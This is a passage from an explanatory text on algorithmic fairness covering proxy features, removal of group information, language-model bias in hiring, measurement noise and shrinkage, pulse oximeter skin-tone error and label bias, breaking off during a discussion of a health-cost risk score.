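In the broadest sense, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. This definition excludes very little because, as Tschantz points out, almost any interesting variable correlates at least weakly with an attribute such as race. The correlation can also vary by place, so a feature might be unrelated to the attribute across Georgia but closely related to it in Atlanta. How much a feature reveals also depends on the other features. The language someone speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are an immigrant if the country they live in is also known.

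A causal definition is narrower but leaves out some obvious cases. Tschantz describes an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both willingness and low medical bills, but neither causes the other. The question could still screen out people with expensive conditions.

Comparing people within the same group shows whether a feature is useful only because it tracks group membership. Suppose a town has two postcodes, North and South, and two groups of equal size. Group 1 makes up 80% of North, and group 2 makes up 80% of South. In both postcodes, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repay their loans. A classifier that uses only postcode gives North a score of 0.56 and South a score of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South, so it approves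 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The gap between the groups is 20 percentage points in repayment but 60 in approvals, even though postcode does not predict repayment within either group.

The bank's credit histories pass this test, because they predict repayment equally well within each group. But a lender that never records group membership can't make this comparison.

Intention is also a separate matter. A lender might adopt the North–South rule to keep out group 2, or a training program might produce the same rule without anyone intending that result. Either way, the same applicants would be refused. The table applies all four meanings to some harder cases.

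| Case | Correlated with group? | Caused by group? | Useful only because it tracks group? | Chosen to discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode in lending | Yes, where neighbourhoods are segregated | Partly, if discrimination limited where people could live | Partly, though local job losses can also affect repayment | Depends on the lender |
| Taste in music in lending | Often | Perhaps, through upbringing | Probably | Depends on the lender |
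| Genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia | Yes | Arguably, through ancestry | No, because it detects the gene variant responsible | No |
| Symptom commoner in one sex, in diagnosis | Yes | Often | No, if it indicates the disease in both sexes | No |

Tschantz finds it odd to call the sickle-cell test a proxy for race, since the gene is much more closely connected to the disease than race is to either. The symptom is less clear-cut. It may be more common in women only because the disease is, in which case ignoring it would harm patients of both sexes. But if healthy women also have the symptom more often than healthy men, it is weaker evidence of disease in women, and a blind classifier that relies on it will raise more false alarms among them. Postcode is harder still to judge because it carries information about both local conditions and group membership, so deleting it to remove the group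 information also removes the information about local conditions.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes these as the two long-standing concerns of discrimination law. During 2026, federal agencies abandoned much of their work on disparate impact. The Transportation and Education Departments withdrew their rules in June and July (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026; ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar change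 for health programmes. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). By the autumn, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced two lawsuits over its weaker lending rules (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and agencies cannot repeal statutes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) notes that in June a federal judge ordered Workday, a maker of screening software, to face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age. EU law forbids indirect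 discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The EU's AI Act also classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which means they require assessment and continuing monitoring.

### Would removing all group information end the disparity?

If deleting one column isn't enough, a natural response is to remove every trace of group from the data. The argument for doing so has four premises:

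1. Decisions can differ systematically between groups only if the classifier has information about group.
2. Developers can remove that information.
3. The disparity that matters is the difference in how often groups receive the positive decision.
4. Removing the information destroys little that the classifier needs.

If all four are true, removing group information ends the disparity with little downside. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, examine the argument with proofs and experiments. They focus on a model's representation, the numbers it calculates from the inputs and uses to make a prediction. Developers can train a model so that its representation contains less information about group membership, even when that information is spread over many inputs.

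The argument correctly starts from the premise that decision rates can differ between groups only if the representation contains group information. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so does any decision based on it. Parikh and colleagues call this condition marginal invariance and write it Z ⟂ A, meaning that the representation Z is statistically independent of group A. It guarantees demographic parity (equal decision rates across groups) but not equal error rates, so the argument depends on the claim that decision rates are what matter.

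Class-conditional invariance, written Z ⟂ A | Y, requires the groups' distributions of Z to match only among people with the same outcome. At the bank, repayers would look the same in both groups, and so would defaulters, but one group could still contain more repayers. This condition guarantees equalized odds.

When base rates differ, marginal invariance makes errors unavoidable. If e₀ and e₁ are the shares of wrong decisions in two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are their base rates, every classifier that satisfies demographic parity obeys

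e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If a classifier approves a share q of a group in which a share π repays, its error rate for that group is at least |q − π|, because it approves too many people or too few. Demographic parity requires the same q for both groups, so if their repayment rates differ, the classifier must make errors in at least one group.

At the bank, where 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repay, approving both groups at the same rate means that their error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the bank can predict repayment perfectly. If it approves 50 of the 100 people in each group, it refuses 10 of group 1's 60 repayers and approves 10 of group 2's defaulters. Every repayer in group 2 gets a loan, but only 83% of those in group 1 do, so the bank violates equal opportunity. If it approves 60 people in each group, it makes all 20 errors in group 2.

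This bound counts a decision as an error when it disagrees with the recorded label. Someone who accepts the "we're all equal" assumption and attributes the recorded gap between groups to biased labels would regard some of these errors as corrections, especially because features that reveal group membership help a classifier reproduce that bias.

Class-conditional invariance is generally incompatible with calibration within groups when base rates differ. It can also hide real differences among people with the same label. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it, matching the two groups' distributions forces the model to represent a severe case in a woman the same way as a milder case in a man.

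### What happened when researchers removed it

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tables of data about people and two chest X-ray tasks. The tables included Adult, American census records used to predict income, and COMPAS, data on whether defendants reoffended. To vary the gap in base rates, they used the tables unchanged, equalized the base rates, or removed half or three-quarters of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. For the X-rays, they compared the original data with a version without half of the women's positive cases.

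In 1,860 training runs, they compared ordinary training, which simply minimises error, with methods designed to remove group information at various strengths. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict group from the finished representations. This step matters because the methods can fail to remove that information.

The table shows the results when half of the lower-rate group's positive cases are missing and removal is at its strongest setting. AUROC is another name for AUC, and here it measures how well the model separates people with positive outcomes from those with negative outcomes. The equalized-odds gap measures how far error rates differ between groups, so lower is better.

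| Data | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: class-conditional | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary | Gap: marginal | Gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
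| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On Adult, marginal invariance cut the gap in positive decisions between groups from 0.40 to 0.04, as its definition implies. But predictions became much less accurate, errors became more unequal between groups, and the gap in the reliability of positive predictions rose from 0.18 to 0.49. The same pattern was stronger in the Dutch data. The equalized-odds gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in the other three, so removing group information can create new bias but doesn't always.

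Class-conditional invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap in six tasks and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception, Communities and Crime, had fewer than 80 cases in one of the subsets that the method had to match. Class-conditional invariance is also more robust to population changes. When the researchers trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with very unequal base rates, marginal invariance no longer produced demographic parity, while class-conditional invariance kept the equalized-odds gap small.

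The size of these effects depends on the setup. The researchers created the large base-rate differences by deleting cases, and they chose each decision threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the marginal models for Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS made few positive predictions, which made the gaps between groups look smaller. But the bound on combined error doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is the stronger reason to reject the premise that removal does little harm.

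No method removed all the group information either. On the Adult dataset, marginal invariance reduced the best probe's AUC from 0.93 to 0.58, but on the X-rays the probes still reached 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98.

Parikh and colleagues use this to explain why many earlier studies reported that removing group information made models fairer. They suggest that the earlier methods removed only part of the information, which reduced any reliance on group that the task did not require. The X-ray results fit this explanation, since group information fell sharply but did not disappear, and the equalized-odds gap halved with almost no loss of accuracy. The Dutch results also fit, since mild removal barely changed the gap and full removal made it much larger. On Adult, however, the gap was larger than under ordinary training at every strength of removal. The researchers did not repeat the earlier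 studies, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

There is still good reason to remove some group information. A model can learn to identify a patient's sex from an X-ray and use it as a shortcut instead of relying on signs of disease. In the experiments, all the ordinarily trained models encoded more group information than accurate prediction required. Marginal invariance is also reasonable when base rates are nearly equal, and it can help when developers must adapt a model to a population whose outcomes they don't know. Otherwise, the experiments support using class-conditional invariance.

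Features that reveal group membership can also help reduce disparities. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train models to recognise facial attributes without using information about sex or age. Their method finds other attributes across which a model's accuracy varies most, on the assumption that some correlate with sex or age, and retrains the model to separate the resulting categories more clearly. They report a significant reduction in bias by sex and age. The method relies on these correlations, so it would not work if a developer had first removed every attribute correlated with sex or age.

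### Language models and unstated group membership

A language model that screens job applicants already contains associations from its training text, even if the employer never trains it on past hiring decisions. An applicant's name, dialect or hobbies can trigger these associations. Researchers look for such effects by changing one cue and keeping everything else the same.

An applicant's name can change how a model rates a job application, but the direction of the effect varies between models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, advanced applicants with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier experiment found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-associated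 names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues think developers' later efforts to correct the models' behaviour explain the reversal, but they didn't test this directly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding a name to an anonymous résumé raised its score in some models and lowered it in others.

The findings on dialect are less reassuring. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard American English versions that had the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They generally rated the African American English versions worse, and the difference grew when the prompt included both versions, as it might when a model ranks job candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the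 average effect was about 52% larger in the side-by-side comparison. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found similar bias in housing-related judgements, which extended to Nigerian varieties of English.

It may be partly true that developers have dealt with names and overlooked subtler cues, but the studies are hard to compare because they used different models, and rating a tweet is a different task from making a hiring decision. Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating the dialect explicitly often made the bias worse, which is hard to explain if the models avoid bias whenever group membership is obvious.

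The test with Singapore résumés more closely resembles a real decision. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version that lacked the added details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, while applicants with Indian-associated details did worst. Asking the models to explain their choices increased the average difference slightly, to 7.2 points. Some details may be relevant to a job. For example, membership of a robotics club could indicate technical skill. But in another test of four models, where only the stated languages differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

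Researchers chose the cues in these experiments for how clearly they signal group membership. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations, adding a question about salary, benefits, law, medicine or politics to the end of each. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000. When a more powerful model was asked to infer seven characteristics of the users, it did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two.

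The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the advice. Some topics are more common in some groups, so topic is a proxy in the sense that it correlates with group, but the models did not need to infer a user's group for group membership to affect their answers. An audit that gives a model explicit group labels could miss this effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the choice of cue changes the conclusions about bias. A model that treats applicants equally when only their names differ may still treat them unequally when they write in different dialects.

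## Features that measure one group less accurately

A feature can cause a disparity without revealing anyone's group, because the same recorded value can mean different things for different people. The college's admissions test, for example, scored everyone in group 2 ten points too low. A test can also be right on average for both groups but much less consistent for one. These two faults affect decisions differently, and a classifier that doesn't know people's groups can't fully correct either.

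### Shift and noise

We can write a test score as the sum of three parts:

X = θ + s + e

Here θ is the applicant's ability, s is an amount the test adds to every score in the applicant's group, and e is random noise that averages zero. A shift is a difference in s between groups. Noise is unequal if e varies more in one group than in the other.

Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In group 1, the test has no shift and a noise variance of 0.25. The table compares group 1 with two versions of group 2, one with a shift and one with extra noise.

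| Admit everyone who scores above | Group 1 | Group 2 if scores are 0.5 too low | Group 2 if noise variance is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.0% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 32.7% | 50% |
| −1.5 | 91.0% | 81.4% | 85.6% |

The downward shift in group 2's scores lowers the number of its applicants admitted at every cut-off. The effect of noise depends on how selective the college is, because noise spreads scores out in both directions. With noisier scores, more group 2 applicants get into a college that takes only the top scorers, and fewer get into one that rejects only the weakest. An auditor who compared average scores would miss the noise, since it leaves group 2's average unchanged.

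### Estimating ability from a noisy score

A college that knows how noisy its test is need not take scores at face value. It can start from the average ability in the applicant's group, μ, and move some fraction b of the way towards the score:

estimate = μ + b(X − μ)

If there is no shift, this estimate misses the true ability by (1 − b)(θ − μ) − b·e. Ability and noise are independent, so the average squared error is (1 − b)²·V + b²·N, where V is the variance of ability and N is the variance of the noise. The error is smallest when b = V/(V + N). This fraction is the test's reliability, ρ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. The best estimate is therefore a weighted average of the person's score and the group mean:

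estimate = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, trace the formula to Kelley's 1927 work. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it moves each score towards the mean, and it moves scores further when the test is less reliable. When ability and noise both follow bell curves, the estimate equals the average ability of everyone in the group with that score.

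With a noise variance of 0.25 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. A score of 1.5 gives an estimated ability of 1.2 in group 1 but 0.75 in group 2. If the college admits everyone with an estimated ability above 1, applicants need a score above 1.25 in group 1 and above 2 in group 2. The next table compares this rule with the raw cut-off of 1.5. An applicant is qualified if their true ability is above 1.

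| Rule | Group | Admitted | Qualified applicants admitted | Admitted applicants who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 1.5 | 1 | 9.0% | 49% | 86% |
| Score above 1.5 | 2 | 14.4% | 50% | 55% |
| Estimated ability above 1 | 1 | 13.2% | 64% | 78% |
| Estimated ability above 1 | 2 | 7.9% | 33% | 66% |

The same test favours group 2 under the raw cut-off and group 1 under shrinkage. With the raw cut-off, qualified applicants from both groups have nearly the same chance of admission, and most of the extra applicants admitted from group 2 are unqualified people who scored high by luck. Shrinkage excludes many of them, but it also leaves a qualified applicant from group 2 with only half the chance of one from group 1.

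The second rule requires knowing each applicant's group. A blind classifier that learns from accurate records of ability has to blend the two groups' estimates, as the bank's blind score did for medium credit histories. If the groups are of equal size, it estimates an ability of 0.96 for a score of 1.5, when the correct estimates are 1.2 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2. Because the blended estimate rises steadily with the score, any cut-off on it is equivalent to a single cut-off on the raw score. A cut-off of 1 on the blended estimate admits everyone who scores above about 1.56, which is 8.1% of group 1 and 13.5% of group 2. If other features reveal group membership, however, the classifier can learn to discount group 2's high scores and move towards the second rule.

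Better estimates don't settle whether a college should use group membership this way. An applicant with an ability of 2 can expect an estimate of 1.6 in group 1 but 1.0 in group 2. For this reason, *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* warns researchers against directly comparing shrunken scores across samples, even when the model allows for differences in how the test works. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who accepts the use of group information in diagnosis, where accuracy matters most, but not in a contest for places. They tend to agree with him, but add that ignoring group membership also has drawbacks.

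### From statistical discrimination to implicit variance

Economists studied rules of the second kind long before machine learning. The theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow began in the early 1970s, explains how employers with no dislike of a group can still treat its members differently. These employers can't observe skill directly, so they use group membership to interpret what they can observe.

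*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes two families of models. In those that follow Phelps, the groups can differ from the start. Those that follow Arrow begin with identical groups, but employers come to expect less from one of them. Its members then gain less from training, so they train less, which makes the employers' low expectations correct.

The college's noisy test fits the first family. If firms used it to pay workers their estimated skill, average pay would be the same in both groups, but pay would vary less in group 2. Firms would underpay its most able members and overpay its least able. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) shows that this type of discrimination arises precisely from differences in how much people's observable traits reveal about their skill. The paper applies Blackwell's theorem, a standard result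 for ranking information sources by their usefulness to decision-makers, and suggests that such discrimination is inevitable.

In these models the employer knows how noisy each group's signals are. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers a recruiter who doesn't. Implicit variance here means unequal noise that the decision-maker is unaware of. It might arise because a recruiter has less experience judging one group, or because one group's performance varies more from day to day. In the paper's model, true quality has the same distribution in both groups, every estimate is right on average, and the recruiter picks the highest estimates without considering group membership.

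They prove that this blind rule over-selects the noisier group when there are places for fewer than half the candidates, and under-selects it when there are places for more than half. The best possible rule, which shrinks each estimate, does the reverse. Demographic parity, which selects the same share of each group, lies between the two. As the mix of groups selected changes, the average quality of the people selected rises to a single peak and then falls. Moving from the blind rule to demographic parity therefore always improves that average, except when exactly half the candidates get places, because all three rules then coincide.

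To illustrate the theorem with the college's numbers, suppose the groups are equal in size and the college has places for 11.7% of applicants, the share who score above 1.5.

| Rule | Group 1 admitted | Group 2 admitted | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 9.0% | 14.4% | 1.31 |
| Equal shares of each group | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Highest estimated ability | 14.4% | 9.0% | 1.36 |

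The gain from equal shares is small here, but it grows with the difference in noise. Emelianov and colleagues tested the idea on less tidy data, the marks of 384,977 students in a 2009 Indian university entrance exam. They treated the marks as the students' true quality and added artificial noise, usually more for women. When there were few places and the estimates for women were very noisy, demographic parity raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both sexes, demographic parity lowered average quality by about 2%, because more men had very high marks. The researchers chose the noise themselves, so the experiment shows how the effect depends on the amount of noise, but not how noisy real recruiters' judgements are.

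Demographic parity is less helpful when recruiters first draw up a shortlist and then learn each candidate's true quality at interview. It still improves the final choice if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of posts, but in the simulations it lowered the quality of that choice by up to 2% for some longer lists. Equal shares on the shortlist could also widen the gap between the groups in the final selection. The theorem compares demographic parity only with a blind rule, and a recruiter who already shrinks the estimates correctly would lose quality by switching to equal shares.

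### Equal noise can still cause unequal errors

A blind model can make larger errors for one group even when the feature is equally noisy for everyone and has no shift. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this with unlimited data and perfectly accurate outcomes, which rules out the usual explanations.

In their example, the outcome equals a true feature that averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other. The first group is twice as large, so the overall average is 2. The true feature has a variance of 8/3 across the whole population, and the recorded version adds noise with a variance of 1. The best-fitting straight line therefore has a slope of (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11, instead of the correct slope of 1:

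prediction = 6/11 + (8/11) × recorded feature

The model's predictions shrink towards the mean of the whole population. On average, it predicts 3.45 for the group whose true average is 4, an underestimate of 0.55, and 1.27 for the group whose true average is 1, an overestimate of 0.27.

For a single feature, Khani and Liang show that the gap between the groups' average errors is (1 − ρ) × |β| × |difference in group means|, where β is the feature's true effect on the outcome. The gap disappears if the feature has no noise or the groups have the same mean. Differences in variance and group size affect the gap in squared error. Omitting a feature has the same effect as recording it with infinite noise, so the result also covers models that lack a relevant feature.

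Giving the model each person's group brings the average error to zero in both groups, but it also makes the model shrink its estimate for each person towards their own group's mean. As a result, people from different groups with the same true feature receive different predictions, 1.8 apart on average in this example. If the groups later become alike, the blind model's gap disappears immediately, while the model that uses group continues to treat them differently until it has learned from enough new data.

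Khani and Liang found the same pattern in real data. When they added noise or dropped features, the gap between groups widened in predictions of crime rates in American communities and of school pupils' final grades, where the groups differed. The gap did not widen in predictions of law students' grades, where the groups were similar.

### Why an unbiased test does not predict identically

Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, met the same problem when they tried to define an unbiased test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces one definition to Anne Cleary, who in the 1960s called a test biased if predictions from a single line fitted to all groups together were consistently too high or too low for one group. A test without this bias has prediction invariance, meaning that the same score predicts the same later performance in every group.

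The rival definition, measurement invariance, requires that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. In symbols, P(X | θ, A = a) is the same for every group a. This rules out both shift and unequal noise. Roger Millsap proved in the 1990s that the two definitions generally conflict when groups differ in ability, though many psychologists had treated them as nearly equivalent.

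The shrinkage formula shows why. Suppose a student's later grade is Y = k + cθ plus unrelated luck, with the same k and c in both groups. The average grade among members of a group who score x is then

k + c(1 − ρ)μ + cρx

When the test is equally noisy for everyone, the slope cρ is the same in both groups only if ability has the same variance in both. Even then, the group with the higher average ability has the higher intercept. Suppose the groups average 0.5 and −0.5, ability has a variance of 1 in each, and the noise variance is 0.25. People who score 1 then have an average ability of 0.9 in the higher group and 0.7 in the lower, because a high score is more often the result of luck in a group where high ability is rarer.

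*A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, gives the exact conditions under which measurement invariance and prediction invariance can both hold, assuming that a single ability underlies the test and the later outcome and that the relationships are linear. Full measurement invariance and equal slopes can hold together only if ability has the same variance in both groups. When they do, the theorems in Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) imply that the group with the higher average ability must have the higher intercept, so prediction invariance also requires equal average ability. A test with no noise would not have to meet these conditions, but every real test has some noise.

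Conversely, the two prediction lines in the example would coincide only if the test scored everyone in the lower group 0.25 points too low. Borsboom and colleagues consider this a good reason to define an unbiased test by measurement invariance. They also note that prediction invariance depends on an arbitrary choice of which later outcome to predict and when.

A test that satisfies measurement invariance can still make more errors in one group than in another. Borsboom and colleagues imagine that everyone is qualified, with an ability of either 1 or 2, and that a test rejects 16% of people at the first level and 2% at the second, regardless of group. If 80% of one group are at the first level and 80% of the other are at the second, the test wrongly rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second. The first group's rate is higher because more of its members are near the cut-off, where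 most of the errors occur.

In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable candidates who were accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected a reversed inequality in the 2008 paper and extended its main result to many distributions other than the bell curve.

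A test can overpredict a group's grades and still be biased against that group. Even a perfectly unbiased test overpredicts for a group with a lower average, and a test with a moderate shift against that group can do so too. In American college admissions, some researchers took overprediction as evidence that the SAT was not biased against Black students. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Cleary found little sign of bias in the test at three colleges, and that larger studies later found it predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

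*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined measurement and prediction together, using data on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. It estimated a common factor behind the SAT's reading, writing and mathematics sections. At the same level of this factor, Black students scored on average 0.35 standard deviations lower than white students in mathematics, and Hispanic students 0.19 lower, with almost no difference in writing. Yet Black students' first-year grades were also 0.17 points lower than those of white students at the same level, so a test section can understate a group's level on the factor even when the group's grades are overpredicted.

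About a quarter of the statistically significant differences in prediction disappeared once the researchers accounted for noise in the test scores. The estimates of the shift are less certain because the method must assume that at least one section measures both groups the same way, and the researchers chose reading. If reading scores were also too low for Black students, the true shift in mathematics would be larger than 0.35.

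Test designers face a similar limitation when they look for individual questions that are harder for one group than for equally able members of another. They usually judge ability by the total test score, so a fault shared by every question can go unnoticed. One of their methods searches for subgroups in which questions work differently, and *FairTree* (2026) adapts it to audit machine-learning models.

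### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Blood oxygen is easier to check than ability because laboratories can measure it accurately in arterial blood. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip, and melanin in the skin affects the estimate.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's health service had given to Covid patients for home use. It compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. On average, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

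This small shift had a large effect on missed cases. The home-monitoring guidance told patients to seek medical help at readings of 94% or below. When true oxygen was at or below 92%, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as expected if readings were too high. A blind triage program that used these readings would make the same errors, however well it was trained.

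Pulse oximeter errors also vary more for Black patients than for white patients. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) uses pooled results from earlier studies, in which readings were too high by an average of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, and the standard deviations of the errors were 4.48 and 3.80. The paper calculates from these figures that when the reading is 94%, the true level is below 88% in 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients. Under the same formula, the figure for white patients would rise to about 10% if only their average error matched that of Black patients, and to about 11% if only their standard deviation did, so the two differences contribute almost equally to the gap.

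The calculation is rough because it assumes that errors follow the same distribution at every oxygen level, but Martin and colleagues found that the devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Across all readings, though, Black patients' modeled risk of a hidden low level is 2.1 times that of white patients, close to the ratio of 1.84 in the pooled studies.

Benner and colleagues attribute the shift to the range of wavelengths the devices emit. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. Manufacturers calibrate the devices mainly on people with light skin, but calibrating on darker skin would only move the error to other patients. Correcting each reading for skin tone could remove the average shift, but the extra noise would remain. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) argues more generally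 that when noise differs between groups, a better model or more training cases can't remove the resulting gap, and only measuring additional variables may reduce it.

In one study that Benner and colleagues cite, taking several readings cut the rate of hidden low oxygen by about two thirds in both groups, but Black patients' risk was still about 1.5 times that of white patients. Benner and colleagues propose using light of a single wavelength for each colour, which should reduce both faults. They estimate that this would cut the risk by 83% for Black patients and 65% for white patients, although these figures come from extrapolating to skin without melanin, not from trials of a new device.

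## Labels that record the wrong outcome for some groups

A classifier trained on faulty oximeter readings can still learn from accurate outcomes how often patients with a given reading turned out to be ill. If the recorded outcomes are wrong too, the classifier learns to reproduce their errors, and testing it on more of the same records won't reveal them.

### Misses, false records and wrong targets

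For a yes/no outcome, two rates describe how the recorded label Y departs from the true outcome Y*. The miss rate m is the chance that a true positive appears as a negative, P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, X = x, A = a). The false-record rate f is the chance that a true negative appears as a positive. If p is the true chance of a positive outcome for people with features x in group a, the chance that their label is wrong is

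P(Y ≠ Y* | X = x, A = a) = p·m + (1 − p)·f

All three quantities on the right can vary with x and a. Label bias is error whose size or direction differs between groups. Two groups can therefore have the same overall chance of error and still have label bias, if one group's errors are mostly outcomes that went unrecorded and the other's are mostly recorded outcomes that never happened.

Many labels err in only one direction. A disease register may omit people who are ill but seldom list anyone who is healthy. A positive record then requires both that the person is ill and that the register includes them, so the recorded rate is the true rate times one minus the miss rate:

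P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = p × (1 − m)

Suppose 20% of each group has a disease, and the register misses 10% of cases in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The recorded rates are 18% and 12%, a gap that comes entirely from the register. If the true rate in group 2 were 30%, both recorded rates would be 18%, and the real difference would not appear in the register.

Label errors do less harm when every case is equally likely to be missed. If the register missed 40% of cases regardless of the patient's features or group, true rates of 20% and 30% would be recorded as 12% and 18%. Every patient's recorded risk would shrink by the same factor, so a hospital that treats the riskiest 3% would choose the same people, but one that treats everyone above a fixed risk threshold would treat too few. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) note in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*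 that researchers often assume label errors are random in this way, but that evidence in areas such as arrest and offending suggests otherwise.

A label can also be wrong because someone chose the wrong outcome to record. A hospital looking for people with diabetes could use past diagnoses, which miss some cases, and more testing would reduce that error. If it used medical spending instead, the total would measure something other than diabetes even if every bill were correct. The two faults can occur together, because spending records also measure true costs imperfectly, as Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*.

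### The health-cost study

The best-known case of a wrongly chosen label is the medical score mentioned earlier, which used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to a commercial tool, including its inputs, scores and the outcome it predicted. American health systems use such tools to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year.

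The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

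Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare spending. At the median score, it was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

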